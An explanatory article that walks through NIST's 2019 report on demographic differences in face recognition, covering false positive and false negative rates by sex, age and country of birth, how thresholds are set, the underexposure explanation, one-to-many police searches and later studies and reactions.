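# Patrick Grother's 2019 NIST report on demographic differences in face recognition: false negatives, one-to-many search and developer country

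## What the report measured

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check travelers against their passports, and police use it to search mugshot collections. In December 2019 the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NISTIR 8280, a study of how often the software makes mistakes for people of different sex, age, and race or country of birth. The lead author, Patrick Grother, is a computer scientist who runs NIST's face recognition tests. He wrote the study with Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, his colleagues at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

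Those tests, then called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), began in 2000. Companies and universities submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own photographs. Two earlier reports in the series covered overall accuracy. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested whether accuracy differs between groups of people. At the time, use of the technology was growing quickly and claims that it was biased were becoming more common.

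Much of that debate rested on two studies from MIT, by Joy Buolamwini and by Inioluwa Raji and Buolamwini, which found that commercial software often got the sex of black women wrong. That software was built to classify gender, which means assigning one photo to a preset category, whereas a recognition algorithm measures how alike the faces in two photos are, usually for people it has not processed before. Error rates for gender classification therefore reveal very little about the accuracy of recognition. Grother and colleagues still took the MIT work as a warning that a person's group can greatly affect the results of software that processes faces, and that developers differ widely in skill. NIST later divided its testing program the same way, with one branch for recognition and another for analysis, as its *Face Technology Evaluations* explains.

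### From a photo to a decision

Recognition starts with a detector that finds the face in the picture. A second component, typically a neural network trained on labeled photos of many people, turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity. The algorithm then compares two vectors and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match.

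Each developer uses its own scale for the score. The annexes to the report, published as NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), give the threshold at which one in 100,000 comparisons of different white men wrongly produces a match. That threshold was 2.77 for an algorithm from the company 3DiVi and 0.71 for one from Alchera. So a score can't be interpreted until someone has worked out the error rates that go with it, and the system's owner has to choose a threshold that suits the purpose.

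A face recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it associates photos of two different people because the algorithm rates their faces as similar. A false negative occurs when it fails to associate two photos of the same person, because the person's appearance has changed or one of the photos is poor. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. This is one reason Grother told a reporter, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), that no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy.

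The consequences of an error depend on the task. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two photos show the same person, such as a traveler at a gate and the person in the passport. A false negative in verification is mostly a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false positive lets an impostor through. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one photo with a database of enrolled people. A false positive in a search can put a stranger under suspicion. Searches have separate error rates, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and false negative identification rate (FNIR), which depend on how the operator sets up the search.

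### The two error rates in verification

To measure verification, NIST collects two piles of scores. Genuine scores come from pairs of photos of the same person, and impostor scores come from pairs of different people. Write u₁ … u_N for the N genuine scores, v₁ … v_M for the M impostor scores, and T for the threshold. Let H(x) equal 1 when x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Then the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) are:

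FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ H(uᵢ − T)

FMR(T) = (1/M) · Σ H(vᵢ − T)

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above it.

In a hypothetical example, five genuine pairs score 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.51. Of ten impostor pairs, one scores 0.63 and the rest score below 0.60. At T = 0.60, four of the five genuine pairs pass, so FNMR = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. One of the ten impostor pairs also passes, so FMR = 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.70 rejects that impostor pair and lowers FMR to 0, but it also rejects the genuine pair at 0.66 and raises FNMR to 0.4.

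Real systems work with far smaller false match rates. NIST aimed for an FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000, in many of its comparisons. Apple advertises a rate of about one in a million for face unlock on its phones. Grother (2026) uses Apple's figure to illustrate the range in *Face Recognition*, a set of conference slides.

### Why the threshold has to stay fixed

Almost every working system applies one threshold to everybody. A passport gate, for example, does not use a stricter threshold for older women. A test meant to describe such a system therefore has to use the same threshold for every group and report each group's false match and false non-match rates at that threshold. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies instead fix the false match rate separately for each group and then compare the false non-match rates.

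A worked example in the report shows the problem with setting a separate threshold for each group. In it, an agency will accept one false match in 5,000 impostor comparisons, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.0002, and threshold T₁ gives that rate for group X. At T₁, group Y has an FMR of 0.001, five times as high. A researcher who fixes FMR at 0.0002 for both groups reports results for X at T₁ but for Y at a higher threshold, T₂. This hides the fivefold gap. It also overstates the false negative rate for Y, because the agency does not use T₂. Grother and colleagues discount a 2016 paper by El Khiyari and Wechsler partly for this reason.

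The agency could raise the threshold to T₂ for everyone, which would bring Y back to one in 5,000 but cause more false rejections in both groups. It could also give each group its own threshold, but then the gate would have to identify each traveler's group, and a thief who knew the rule could look for passports from the group with the lowest threshold.

For each algorithm, NIST used about 93 million impostor comparisons of mugshots to find the lowest threshold that kept the false match rate (FMR) at or below 0.00003. It then applied that threshold unchanged to photos of people from 24 countries. Any difference in FMR between the countries would also occur in a real system that used one threshold.

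The choice of impostor pairs matters nearly as much as the threshold. Older tests paired people at random, which makes a system look safer than it is. A young woman from Vietnam might be compared with an elderly man from Poland, and hardly any algorithm confuses those two. Somebody who wants to travel on a stolen passport will pick one whose owner is of roughly the same age, sex and origin. When Grother and colleagues paired people this way, the false match rate of an algorithm from Imperial College London rose more than tenfold within each country compared with random pairing.

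### The photographs

The study ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on four sets of photos, which together held 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to NIST's press release, the photos came from working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and the 99 developers were a majority of the industry.

| Photo set | People | Group labels | Photo quality |
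|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | People whom US police booked between 2002 and 2017 | Sex, age, race | Reasonably close to the portrait standard |
| Immigration applications | Applicants born in 24 countries | Sex, age, country of birth | High: staffed interview, dedicated camera and lighting |
| Visas | Applicants of all ages from more than 100 countries | Sex, age, country of birth | Close to the standard, though many are photos of paper prints |
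| Border crossings | Travelers entering the United States | Sex, age, country of birth | Below the standard, because time and surroundings limit the shot |

Only the mugshots have race labels, and these are coarse. They follow an FBI coding scheme, which NIST reproduces in its annex on the mugshots. The code for "Asian" covers Chinese, Japanese, Asian Indian and Samoan people, and the code for "White" includes people of Mexican, Cuban or other Spanish origin "regardless of race". The labels therefore can't be used to measure a difference between, for example, Chinese and Indian faces. The groups are also uneven in size, with 60.2% of the mugshots labelled White, 33.3% Black, 1.1% Asian and 0.7% American Indian. One of the verification experiments had 1,954,864 same-person comparisons for Black men and only 10,995 for Asian women, so the false negative rates of the smaller groups are less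 certain.

For the other three sets, country of birth has to serve as a proxy for race. NIST chose the 24 countries partly because they have had little long-distance immigration, which makes the proxy reasonable, though more so for Japan than for Mexico. It is still a simplification, since in Vietnam, for example, about 85% of people are Kinh and the rest belong to at least 50 other ethnic groups. This may not matter much to a border agency, which has nationality on file and can use error rates by country whether or not country is a good proxy for race.

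### The main result

Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The pattern of false negatives also changed more from one algorithm to the next.

In the immigration photos, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China were exceptions, in that their rates for East Asian faces were not among the highest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Rates were also elevated for black and Asian people, and which of these two groups had the higher rate depended on sex and on the algorithm. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and the elderly had more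 than middle-aged adults.

The Imperial College algorithm's threshold, for example, was meant to give a false match rate of 0.00003, or one in about 33,000 impostor comparisons. When impostors were of the same sex and from the same country, the rate was 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times the Polish rate. The Vietnamese rate is about one in 400, so an owner who relied on the intended rate would underestimate the risk of one Vietnamese traveler passing as another by a factor of 80.

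Bad photography is an unlikely explanation for these gaps. The immigration photos are sharp frontal portraits against a white background, and NIST expects them to be free of blur and similar causes of false matches. The gaps have also persisted in newer software. Grother's 2026 slides include results for a later Innovatrics algorithm, again using one threshold worldwide. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 when both were born in Poland, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

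The results apply to individual algorithms, not to face recognition as a whole. Grother and colleagues refused to average over algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Instead, they published more than 1,200 pages of charts, most of which cover one algorithm each. A police force or an airline generally runs a single algorithm and needs to know that algorithm's error rates. More accurate algorithms make fewer errors overall, and the authors expect them to show smaller differences between groups too.

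### What NIST left out

The study measured differences but did not try to explain them. Grother and colleagues did not relate errors to skin tone or any other facial feature. They had no direct record of skin tone, and estimating it from the photos would have required another algorithm, which might work better for some groups than for others. So the results cannot show whether a high false match rate comes from the training photos, the design of the network or real similarity between faces.

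NIST also tested every algorithm as the developer had submitted it, and did not retrain any on its own photos to see whether the gaps would shrink. Many of the algorithms were prototypes that customers could not necessarily buy as finished products. The study did not cover the people who review the software's suggestions in many real systems and who also make mistakes.

The study used no pictures from the internet or from surveillance video. Critics had already objected that tests on well-made portraits do not carry over to everyday conditions. Grother and his co-authors replied that the differences in false positives show up even in good portraits, and that many government systems use such portraits, in part because the FBI began to push for better mugshots in the 1990s. That reply works for passport offices and booking rooms, but not for a search that starts from a grainy still off a shop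 camera, because the study has no data on such images. The closest it comes to difficult conditions is the set of border crossing photos, taken by an officer who steers a camera toward each traveler in a moving line. The pattern of false negatives changed in those photos.

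## False negatives and image quality

Grother and colleagues measured false negatives in verification by comparing mugshots with other mugshots, immigration application photos with other application photos, and application photos with border crossing photos. They broke the mugshot results down by race and sex, and the border results by country of birth, sex and age (over or under 45).

The main comparisons use the 52 most accurate algorithms, with each one's threshold set to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00001, a third of the 0.00003 used for many of the false positive results.

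### Mugshots and application photos

With mugshots, the best algorithms rejected fewer than 0.5% of same-person pairs, and most rates stayed below 1%. False negative rates were lowest for Black people, somewhat higher for White people, and highest for Asian and American Indian people. Most algorithms also rejected women more often than men, though Grother and colleagues call this effect marginal, since perhaps 98% of women still passed. Younger people often had higher rates too. There were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues make no general statement about sex or age.

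Errors were so rare with pairs of application photos that differences between countries were hard to measure. The report concludes that better photos reduce both false negatives and the differences between groups. Better photos clearly reduce false negatives, but while they shrink the absolute gap between groups, the ratio might stay the same. For example, if an algorithm rejects 2 in 10,000 people from one country and 6 in 10,000 from another, the second rate is three times the first, but a tester with a few thousand pairs from each country would see one or two rejections and could not tell the rates apart.

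### Border crossing photos

The border photos are harder to match because many have low contrast, poor resolution, a turned head, or a face that is off-center or partly outside the frame. Across the algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested on them, the false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10%, and a few algorithms rejected nearly every same-person pair. The most accurate algorithms stayed below 1% for almost every country and group. The best in this test, from VisionLabs, exceeded 1% only for Liberian and Somali women under 45, where it stayed below 1.4%.

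Country of birth made less difference than the choice of algorithm. For the more accurate algorithms, the false negative rate in the worst country was generally two or three times the rate in the best. The report ranks the 24 countries by their average rate over the 50 most accurate algorithms. El Salvador had the lowest rate, followed by Nicaragua, the Philippines and Vietnam. The seven countries with the highest rates were all in Africa or the Caribbean: Jamaica, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Haiti, Liberia and, with the highest rate, Somalia. The differences between the sexes were smaller here, and in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica men had more false negatives than women.

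Black Americans had the fewest false negatives in mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the most in photos taken at the border.

Rates this low are partly the result of developers spending the previous decade training algorithms to tolerate turned heads and poor contrast. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that NIST's own tests mainly gave developers a reason to reduce false negatives overall. The tests gave them much less reason to make false positive rates equal across groups.

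### One algorithm in detail

For each algorithm, NIST also charted both kinds of error on mugshots at a single threshold. These are the results for women with the algorithm from Imperial College London, which was among the more accurate ones:

| Women | False non-match rate | Compared with white women | False match rate | Compared with white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian | 0.0170 | 2.2 times | 0.00050 | at least 50 times |
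| Asian | 0.0143 | 1.9 times | 0.000040 | at least 4 times |
| Black | 0.0036 | 0.5 times | 0.000025 | at least 2.5 times |
| White | 0.0077 | – | 0.00001 or less | – |

The false match ratios are minimums. NIST plotted every false match rate below 0.00001 as 0.00001, so the true rate for white women may be lower than the chart shows. The chart's caption also seems to contain an error. It gives an overall false match rate of 0.0001 at a threshold of 1.437, but Grother and colleagues report elsewhere that a lower threshold, 1.398, already reduces the rate for white men to 0.00001. The real setting was probably much stricter than the caption indicates.

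Among women, Black women had the lowest false non-match rate, at 0.0036. The rate for American Indian women was 0.0170, or 4.7 times as high. The rate for Asian women was 4.0 times as high, and the rate for white women 2.1 times. Among men, the largest ratio was 5.8, between American Indian men at 0.0121 and Black men at 0.0021. All but one of these ratios exceed the usual limit of 3, so this algorithm is one of the exceptions that the report's summary allows for. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for Asian women. With about 11,000 same-person comparisons, as in one of NIST's mugshot experiments, sampling error would move their rate by only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

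Whether false positives differ more than false negatives also depends on which groups one compares. Between American Indian and white women, the false match rate differs by a factor of at least 50 and the false non-match rate by a factor of 2.2, which fits the report's main result. Between Asian and Black women, the false non-match rate differs more, by a factor of 4.0 compared with 1.6 for the false match rate.

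Ratios also don't show how many errors there are. American Indian women had 134 more false rejections per 10,000 same-person comparisons than Black women. They had only about five more false matches per 10,000 impostor comparisons than white women, even though their false match rate was at least 50 times as high. At a door where almost everybody is who they claim to be, nearly all the errors will be false negatives, and Grother and colleagues note that in some access control systems the false negative rate is the only error rate that matters. The few false matches can still do more damage, because each one lets in an impostor.

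Black women had fewer false negatives than white women but more false positives. Both differences would follow if the algorithm gave higher similarity scores to pairs of photos of Black women, whether or not the photos showed the same person. In that case, the lower false negative rate wouldn't mean the algorithm works better for Black women, since part of the reduction would come from higher scores that also cause more false matches. American Indian women had more errors of both kinds, which a general shift in scores can't produce. The algorithm was worse at telling whether two photos of them showed the same person.

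### The underexposure explanation

People with African ancestry had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots and the highest at the border. Grother and colleagues attribute this to the photography. When they looked through the border photos, they saw that dark-skinned travelers often came out too dark, in many cases because of bright light behind them. They did not see this in the mugshots. NIST had considered how to photograph both dark and light skin when it worked on the FBI's mugshot standards in the 1990s.

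A camera that sets its exposure for the whole scene lets in less light when the background is bright. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so much of the face would turn into nearly black pixels in which features are hard to make out. The neural network would then have less information about identity, and the vector it produces would lie further from the vector for the same person's application photo. The similarity score would drop, and for some travelers it would fall below the threshold. The international standard for portraits guards against this by requiring at least seven bits of content in each color channel, or 128 levels of brightness, far more than a badly underexposed face has.

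As a remedy, Grother's report proposes research on cameras that detect the face and set the exposure for it, although it does not identify the camera itself as the cause. It also warns that software that rejects poor photos can itself treat groups differently.

This account is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Grother and colleagues inspected the photos by eye and did not measure brightness or contrast. They suggested a statistical model that would include exposure, cropping and head angle, but said they had not started on it. Such a model would have to separate race from contrast, which tends to vary with race, and from height. The border cameras sit at a fixed height, so ceiling lights in the background may make a very tall traveler come out dark. Grother and colleagues also noted that leading algorithms can match photos with moderately poor exposure, so underexposure would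 have to be fairly severe to matter.

The ranking of countries also doesn't neatly fit the idea that underexposure of dark skin causes false negatives. Ethiopia had the tenth-lowest false negative rate of the 24 countries, better than South Korea, Japan or Poland, while neighboring Somalia had the highest. Ukraine, Poland and Russia had higher rates than every East Asian country in the test. Underexposed dark skin can't explain that, but overexposed pale skin or something unrelated to light might.

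The contrast between mugshots and border photos is weak evidence because the two sets also show different people, grouped by race in one and by country of birth in the other. The two tests that used application photos make a better comparison. Both match a high-quality portrait against a second photo, for people from the same 24 countries, but the second photo is good in one test and often poor in the other. Differences between countries were barely measurable with the good photo and clear with the poor one. This supports the idea that image quality matters, though it can't separate the effect of exposure from those of pose, cropping, resolution or the time between the photos.

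The time between photos also complicates the mugshot results, because ageing strongly affects false negatives. The mugshots span about 15 years, so two photos of the same person can be taken years apart. If the gaps were longer for Asian and American Indian people than for Black people, their false negative rates would be higher even with an algorithm that worked equally well for everyone. Grother and colleagues raise this possibility and say that the result might not be related to race. That makes the ranking of races in the mugshots less secure than the finding that poor photos raise false negatives.

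Grother and colleagues review two earlier studies relevant to false negatives and image quality. Cook and colleagues photographed 525 volunteers in a laboratory and showed that different cameras could produce markedly different pictures of the same person. Similarity scores for photos of the same person were lower for Black volunteers, and the differences between groups changed when the photos were taken up to four years apart instead of on the same day. With a time gap, women scored lower than men. Krishnapriya and colleagues used mugshots of about 13,000 people and, like NIST, found fewer false negatives for African Americans than for white people. The differences were smaller in the better photos.

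### Later experiments with degraded photos

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by degrading a good photo in one controlled way. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues did this in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), using a public collection of mugshots and three open-source algorithms. They took each person's most recent mugshot, blurred it or lowered its resolution, and searched for a match among the older ones. Scores for the right person fell as the photo got worse, while scores for strangers hardly changed. This directly supports the last step of NIST's explanation, in which a poor photo lowers a same-person score.

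With one of the algorithms, ArcFace, the heaviest blur caused a stranger to outscore the right person in more than 1% of searches for women, both Black and white. When the experimenters reduced the photos to 28 by 28 pixels, this happened in more than 10% of searches for women. Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications. But they counted them only for people who were in the database, so in each case the algorithm also failed to rank the right person first, which NIST would count as a miss. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between Black and white people of the same sex. The experiment shows that blur and low resolution can widen a demographic gap, but it provides little evidence about dark skin and did not vary the exposure.

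Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated artificial faces and altered their contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution one at a time, to imitate the pictures that police often have. They then used ArcFace, a face recognition model, to search for 167 altered faces in a database of 167 faces, which included the originals of about half of them. They repeated this 256 times. False negatives rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution and less with changes in brightness and contrast. Asian and Black women generally had the highest false negative rates, and the gaps between groups widened as the pictures got worse. False positives were most common near the original quality, and their highest rate was about one-twentieth of the highest false negative rate.

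The experiment did not really test underexposure, so the weak effect of brightness is not strong evidence against NIST's explanation. When Cuellar and colleagues varied brightness, they only made the pictures brighter. Their lowest contrast setting did darken the faces, because it divided every pixel value by four, but that leaves about 64 levels of brightness, and a real underexposed photo can lose much more. The altered faces were also copies of the ones in the database, so there was no ageing and no change of camera. The results support the broader claim that poor pictures widen the gaps in false negatives, but they do not show how much of the gap at the border comes from exposure.

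Poor quality can also raise false positives. In slides for a June 2026 workshop of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), Grother shows one case where a face of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score with a different person. He also shows results where false negative and false positive rates both rise as the head turns to the side. But Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives declined as pictures got worse. The effect evidently depends on the algorithm and on the type and degree of image damage, so an operator can't assume that bad photos lead only to missed matches.

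### Current results

NIST still publishes false negative results by region of birth in *FRTE Demographics*, whose table dates from March 2025. The report keeps the design of the border test, comparing medium-quality photos from airport immigration counters with high-quality portraits at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00001. For each algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false non-match rates in any region, the ratio between them, and several measures of how much the rates vary.

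One of these measures divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, so a value of 1 means that all regions have the same rate. Suppose four regions have rates of 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.6%, so that the highest is three times the lowest. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.35%, and the measure is 0.6 / 0.35, or about 1.7.

These false negative ratios are not directly comparable with the false positive ratios on the same page. For false positives, NIST compares the best and worst of 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age groups and two sexes. For false negatives, it groups people only by region. Fewer and broader groups tend to produce less extreme rates, so some of the difference between the two ratios comes from how NIST groups people. A broad regional rate can also hide a problem in a smaller group, such as the young Liberian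 and Somali women in the 2019 results.

NIST now names underexposed dark skin as a cause of false negatives, along with overexposed fair skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people, whose faces are then photographed from a different angle. The page gives these as examples and does not estimate how much each contributes.

Algorithms have become much better at handling bad photos. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 found him when he wore sunglasses, when a shadow fell across his face and when his head was turned by 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could find him with his head turned by 90 degrees, although searches with some pictures still failed. The demonstration used one man's photos and measured only whether the search missed him, so it can't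 show whether other groups gained as much. According to his slides, the remaining errors come from very poor image quality, long gaps between photos, children's faces and injury. Race is not on that list, but poor image quality may not affect all groups equally.

### When a second attempt helps

The case for worrying less about false negatives rests largely on the user being able to try again, which is often possible at a passport gate or on a phone. If an algorithm rejects 1.4% of genuine attempts and a second attempt is independent of the first, only about 2 people in 10,000 fail twice. But the attempts may not be independent. If ceiling lights made a traveler's face too dark in the first photo, a second photo taken under the same lights may fail for the same reason. Grother and colleagues measured single comparisons, so their results don't show how often a repeat attempt succeeds. Even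 if a second attempt always succeeded, people from the countries with the highest false negative rates would need one two or three times as often as people from the countries with the lowest.

A second attempt also requires a person who wants the system to recognize them. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which Grother last updated in December 2025, gives the example of someone who is refused a visa and applies again under another name. If the system fails to find the earlier application, the applicant benefits and has no reason to point out the mistake. Similarly, if police search with a photo from a crime scene and miss the person in it, they can't ask that person for a better picture and may never learn that the search went wrong.

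## One-to-many search and its consequences

In a one-to-many search, an algorithm compares a probe photo with a gallery of N enrolled people and returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity score. Grother and colleagues ran one set of searches for people who were not in the gallery and another for people who were. For a threshold T and a list that stops at rank R, the two error rates are:

FPIR(N, T) = (searches for people not enrolled that return at least one candidate scoring T or more) / (all searches for people not enrolled)

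FNIR(N, R, T) = (searches for enrolled people in which the right person ranks below R or scores below T) / (all searches for enrolled people)

A search that returns five strangers above the threshold counts as one false positive, as does a search that returns one. If the software crashes or finds no face in the probe, NIST counts a miss when the person is enrolled and no error otherwise. Grother and colleagues warn that this scoring does not suit checks for visa fraud, where an applicant might deliberately submit a bad photo.

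Some operators set a high threshold. A casino that checks visitors against a list of banned gamblers, for example, expects most searches to return nothing, and its staff look only at the occasional alarm. A detective with a crime scene photo wants leads and may set the threshold to zero. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for someone to compare with the photo. In this kind of investigative search, a search for someone who is not enrolled still returns a full list of other people, so the FPIR is 100% for every group.

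In an invented example, police run 10,000 searches for people from group A and 10,000 for people from group B, none of whom are enrolled. At the chosen threshold, FPIR is 0.1% for group A and 1% for group B, so the searches produce 10 false leads in group A and 100 in group B. If the police set the threshold to zero and ask for 50 candidates per search, each group's searches return 500,000 candidates, all of them wrong. Every search is then a false positive, so FPIR is 100% for both groups and the tenfold difference disappears.

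### Searches of the mugshots

NIST ran three experiments with mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One gallery held 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, another held 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women, and the third held 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men. Each probe photo of an enrolled person was taken in a later year than the enrolled photo, but at most five years later.

At the same threshold, many algorithms had a false positive identification rate roughly ten times as high for black women as for black men. The gap varied by algorithm, and a few had almost none.

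Misses differed less, and most algorithms missed black men less often than white men, usually by a factor well below two. The exceptions included algorithms from 3DiVi, Aware, Eyedea, Idemia, Kedacom, Tevian and Vocord. Searches generally missed women more often than men of the same race. But when Grother and colleagues ignored the threshold and looked only at the top ranks, searches for white women found the right person more often than searches for white men. This was less true of black women.

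Strict thresholds increased missed matches for everyone. An algorithm from Imperial College London missed half of the enrolled people when its threshold was set to reduce FPIR to 0.0001, or one false alarm in 10,000 searches. Grother and colleagues attribute this to very high scores between photos of different people. They rule out mislabeled photos, because fingerprints back up the identities in the mugshot data, and suspect twins and other siblings. They estimate that the data include a few percent of all US adults, so many people in the data will have a close relative there too.

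### False accusations and "immaterial" differences

In its press release, NIST calls differences in one-to-many false positives "particularly important because the consequences could include false accusations", and reports higher false positive rates for African American women. In the report, Grother and colleagues call such differences "immaterial" in investigations, because the software returns 50 candidates regardless and the consequences depend on how people respond to them.

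These statements apply to different searches. FPIR can differ between groups only in searches that use a threshold, so the figures for black women apply to uses such as watchlists and checks for passport fraud. For those uses, Grother and colleagues also warn of false accusations, detention and deportation. Their results don't show that differences in false positives matter most in police investigations, though a reader of the press release could easily think so because the photos were mugshots from the FBI.

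The scores of strangers still affect the order of an investigative list, so the word "immaterial" can mislead too. Grother and colleagues suggest that this is why black women did worse than white women in the top ranks. Photos of different black women tend to get high similarity scores, so a stranger may push the right woman out of first place. These high scores, which cause false positives in a system with a threshold, would then cause misses in a system without one, because a reviewer who looks only at the first few candidates may not see the right woman.

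The order also affects the people who review the list. Grother and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to overlook the right candidate when it was far down a list. The study found little evidence that displayed scores swayed the examiners, but it didn't look at demographic groups. A face reviewer who regularly sees higher scores for black women might come to trust those scores. The report also cites findings that people vary in their ability to match faces, that passport officers often do it poorly, and that results depend partly on the race of both the reviewer and the person in the photo. NIST did not test reviewers, so its results can't show whether human review removes a difference between groups or adds to it.

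The Security Industry Association, a trade group, had more confidence in reviewers. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (February 2020), it quoted the "immaterial" passage and argued that missed matches are the more critical error in investigations. It also wrote that US police had used the technology for over a decade with no known example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest.

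Such examples have since become public. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, cite *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a lawsuit over a false arrest that followed a face recognition search. They attribute false arrests to searches in which the person in the photo is not in the gallery. Without a threshold, the software still returns a list of candidates, and the police cannot tell from the list that every name on it is wrong. A false arrest also requires someone to mistake a candidate for the suspect. The candidate probably looks like the suspect, because the software selects for resemblance, so a reviewer who relies on resemblance alone is a weak safeguard.

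Some police searches also use a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which includes more than 19 million custody photos. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply to a lower setting of the tool. At these rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 4 false leads if the people were white and 550 if they were black. This difference matters even though the searches are investigative.

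Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a biased facial recognition system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

### Algorithms with even false positive rates

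In the simplest kind of search, the algorithm compares the probe with each enrolled person separately. If every comparison with a stranger has the same small chance of a false match, FMR, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them produces a false match is (1 − FMR)^N. So:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small

With a gallery of one million people, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% requires a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100 million. Verification systems are typically set to an FMR between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If the gallery grew to 12 million people and the threshold stayed the same, FPIR would rise from 1% to about 11%. NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) explains that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who resemble the probe. Some algorithms don't compare the probe with everyone,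 but this doesn't necessarily reduce false positives, since they still look for the most similar faces.

Several algorithms did not follow this model. For some, including Idemia's, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups. They also name NEC-3, which by many measures was the most accurate search algorithm they had tested, and list Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as developers of algorithms with stable false positive rates. For all of these algorithms, FPIR was also nearly independent of gallery size.

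NIST searched galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people for black, white and Asian people who were not enrolled, and plotted the median score at each of the top 50 ranks. The scores from an NTechLab algorithm depended on the race and sex of the person being searched for, while those from an Idemia algorithm were nearly uniform across groups. An operator who set a threshold on Idemia's scores would therefore get similar numbers of false alarms for each group.

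Grother and colleagues point out that a search algorithm can draw on the gallery, which a verification algorithm lacks. The search algorithm could, for example, compare the top candidate's score with the others on the list. If a probe resembles many strangers, all the scores will be high, and the software could lower them. That would cancel out a general rise in scores for one group and the rise that comes with a larger gallery. But the report doesn't establish that any of these developers works this way.

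For Idemia, the report cites a talk that Stéphane Gentric gave at a NIST conference in November 2018. Grother and colleagues write that Idemia publicly described its method there, but they don't explain the method. In a passage on training, they cite the same talk for the idea of reducing differences between groups by changing the cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

Similar false positive rates across groups don't guarantee few misses. When NIST ignored the threshold, an Idemia algorithm from June 2018 missed roughly 0.5% to 2% of enrolled people, depending on the group and the length of the list. Imperial College's algorithm, a year newer, missed only roughly 0.2% to 0.5%, although its false positive rates were very uneven. Developers can achieve both high accuracy and stable false positive rates, as NEC did with NEC-3.

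"Undetectable" also applies only to the groups that NIST tested. The search experiments measured error rates for black and white Americans aged 20 to 40, and the score charts added Asian people. Neither covered American Indians, who had the highest false match rates in verification, or compared people from different countries.

### Are the best algorithms free of bias?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, went further than NIST by calling the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist" in the subtitle of *The Critics Were Wrong*. For one-to-many search, ITIF examined ten of the twenty most accurate algorithms, the ones for which NIST's *Annex 16* (2019) gives errors by race and sex.

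ITIF reports that at least six of the ten had a higher false positive rate for black men than for white men at one threshold and a lower rate at another. This is some evidence against a consistent disadvantage for black men, but it isn't evidence of equal treatment, because a system runs at one threshold and at most thresholds one group will have more false positives. Some reversals might be due to chance, since strict thresholds leave few false positives, but ITIF doesn't test for that. It also doesn't compare false positives in searches for black women, the group for which NIST's press release reports higher rates.

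ITIF also writes that the most accurate identification algorithms have undetectable differences. NIST made the narrower claim that some highly accurate algorithms had undetectable differences and that the most equitable ones ranked among the most accurate. An algorithm can still be accurate without being equitable. Of ITIF's ten algorithms, Grother and colleagues name only NEC-3 as having stable false positives, and they use another, from NTechLab, to illustrate differences between groups.

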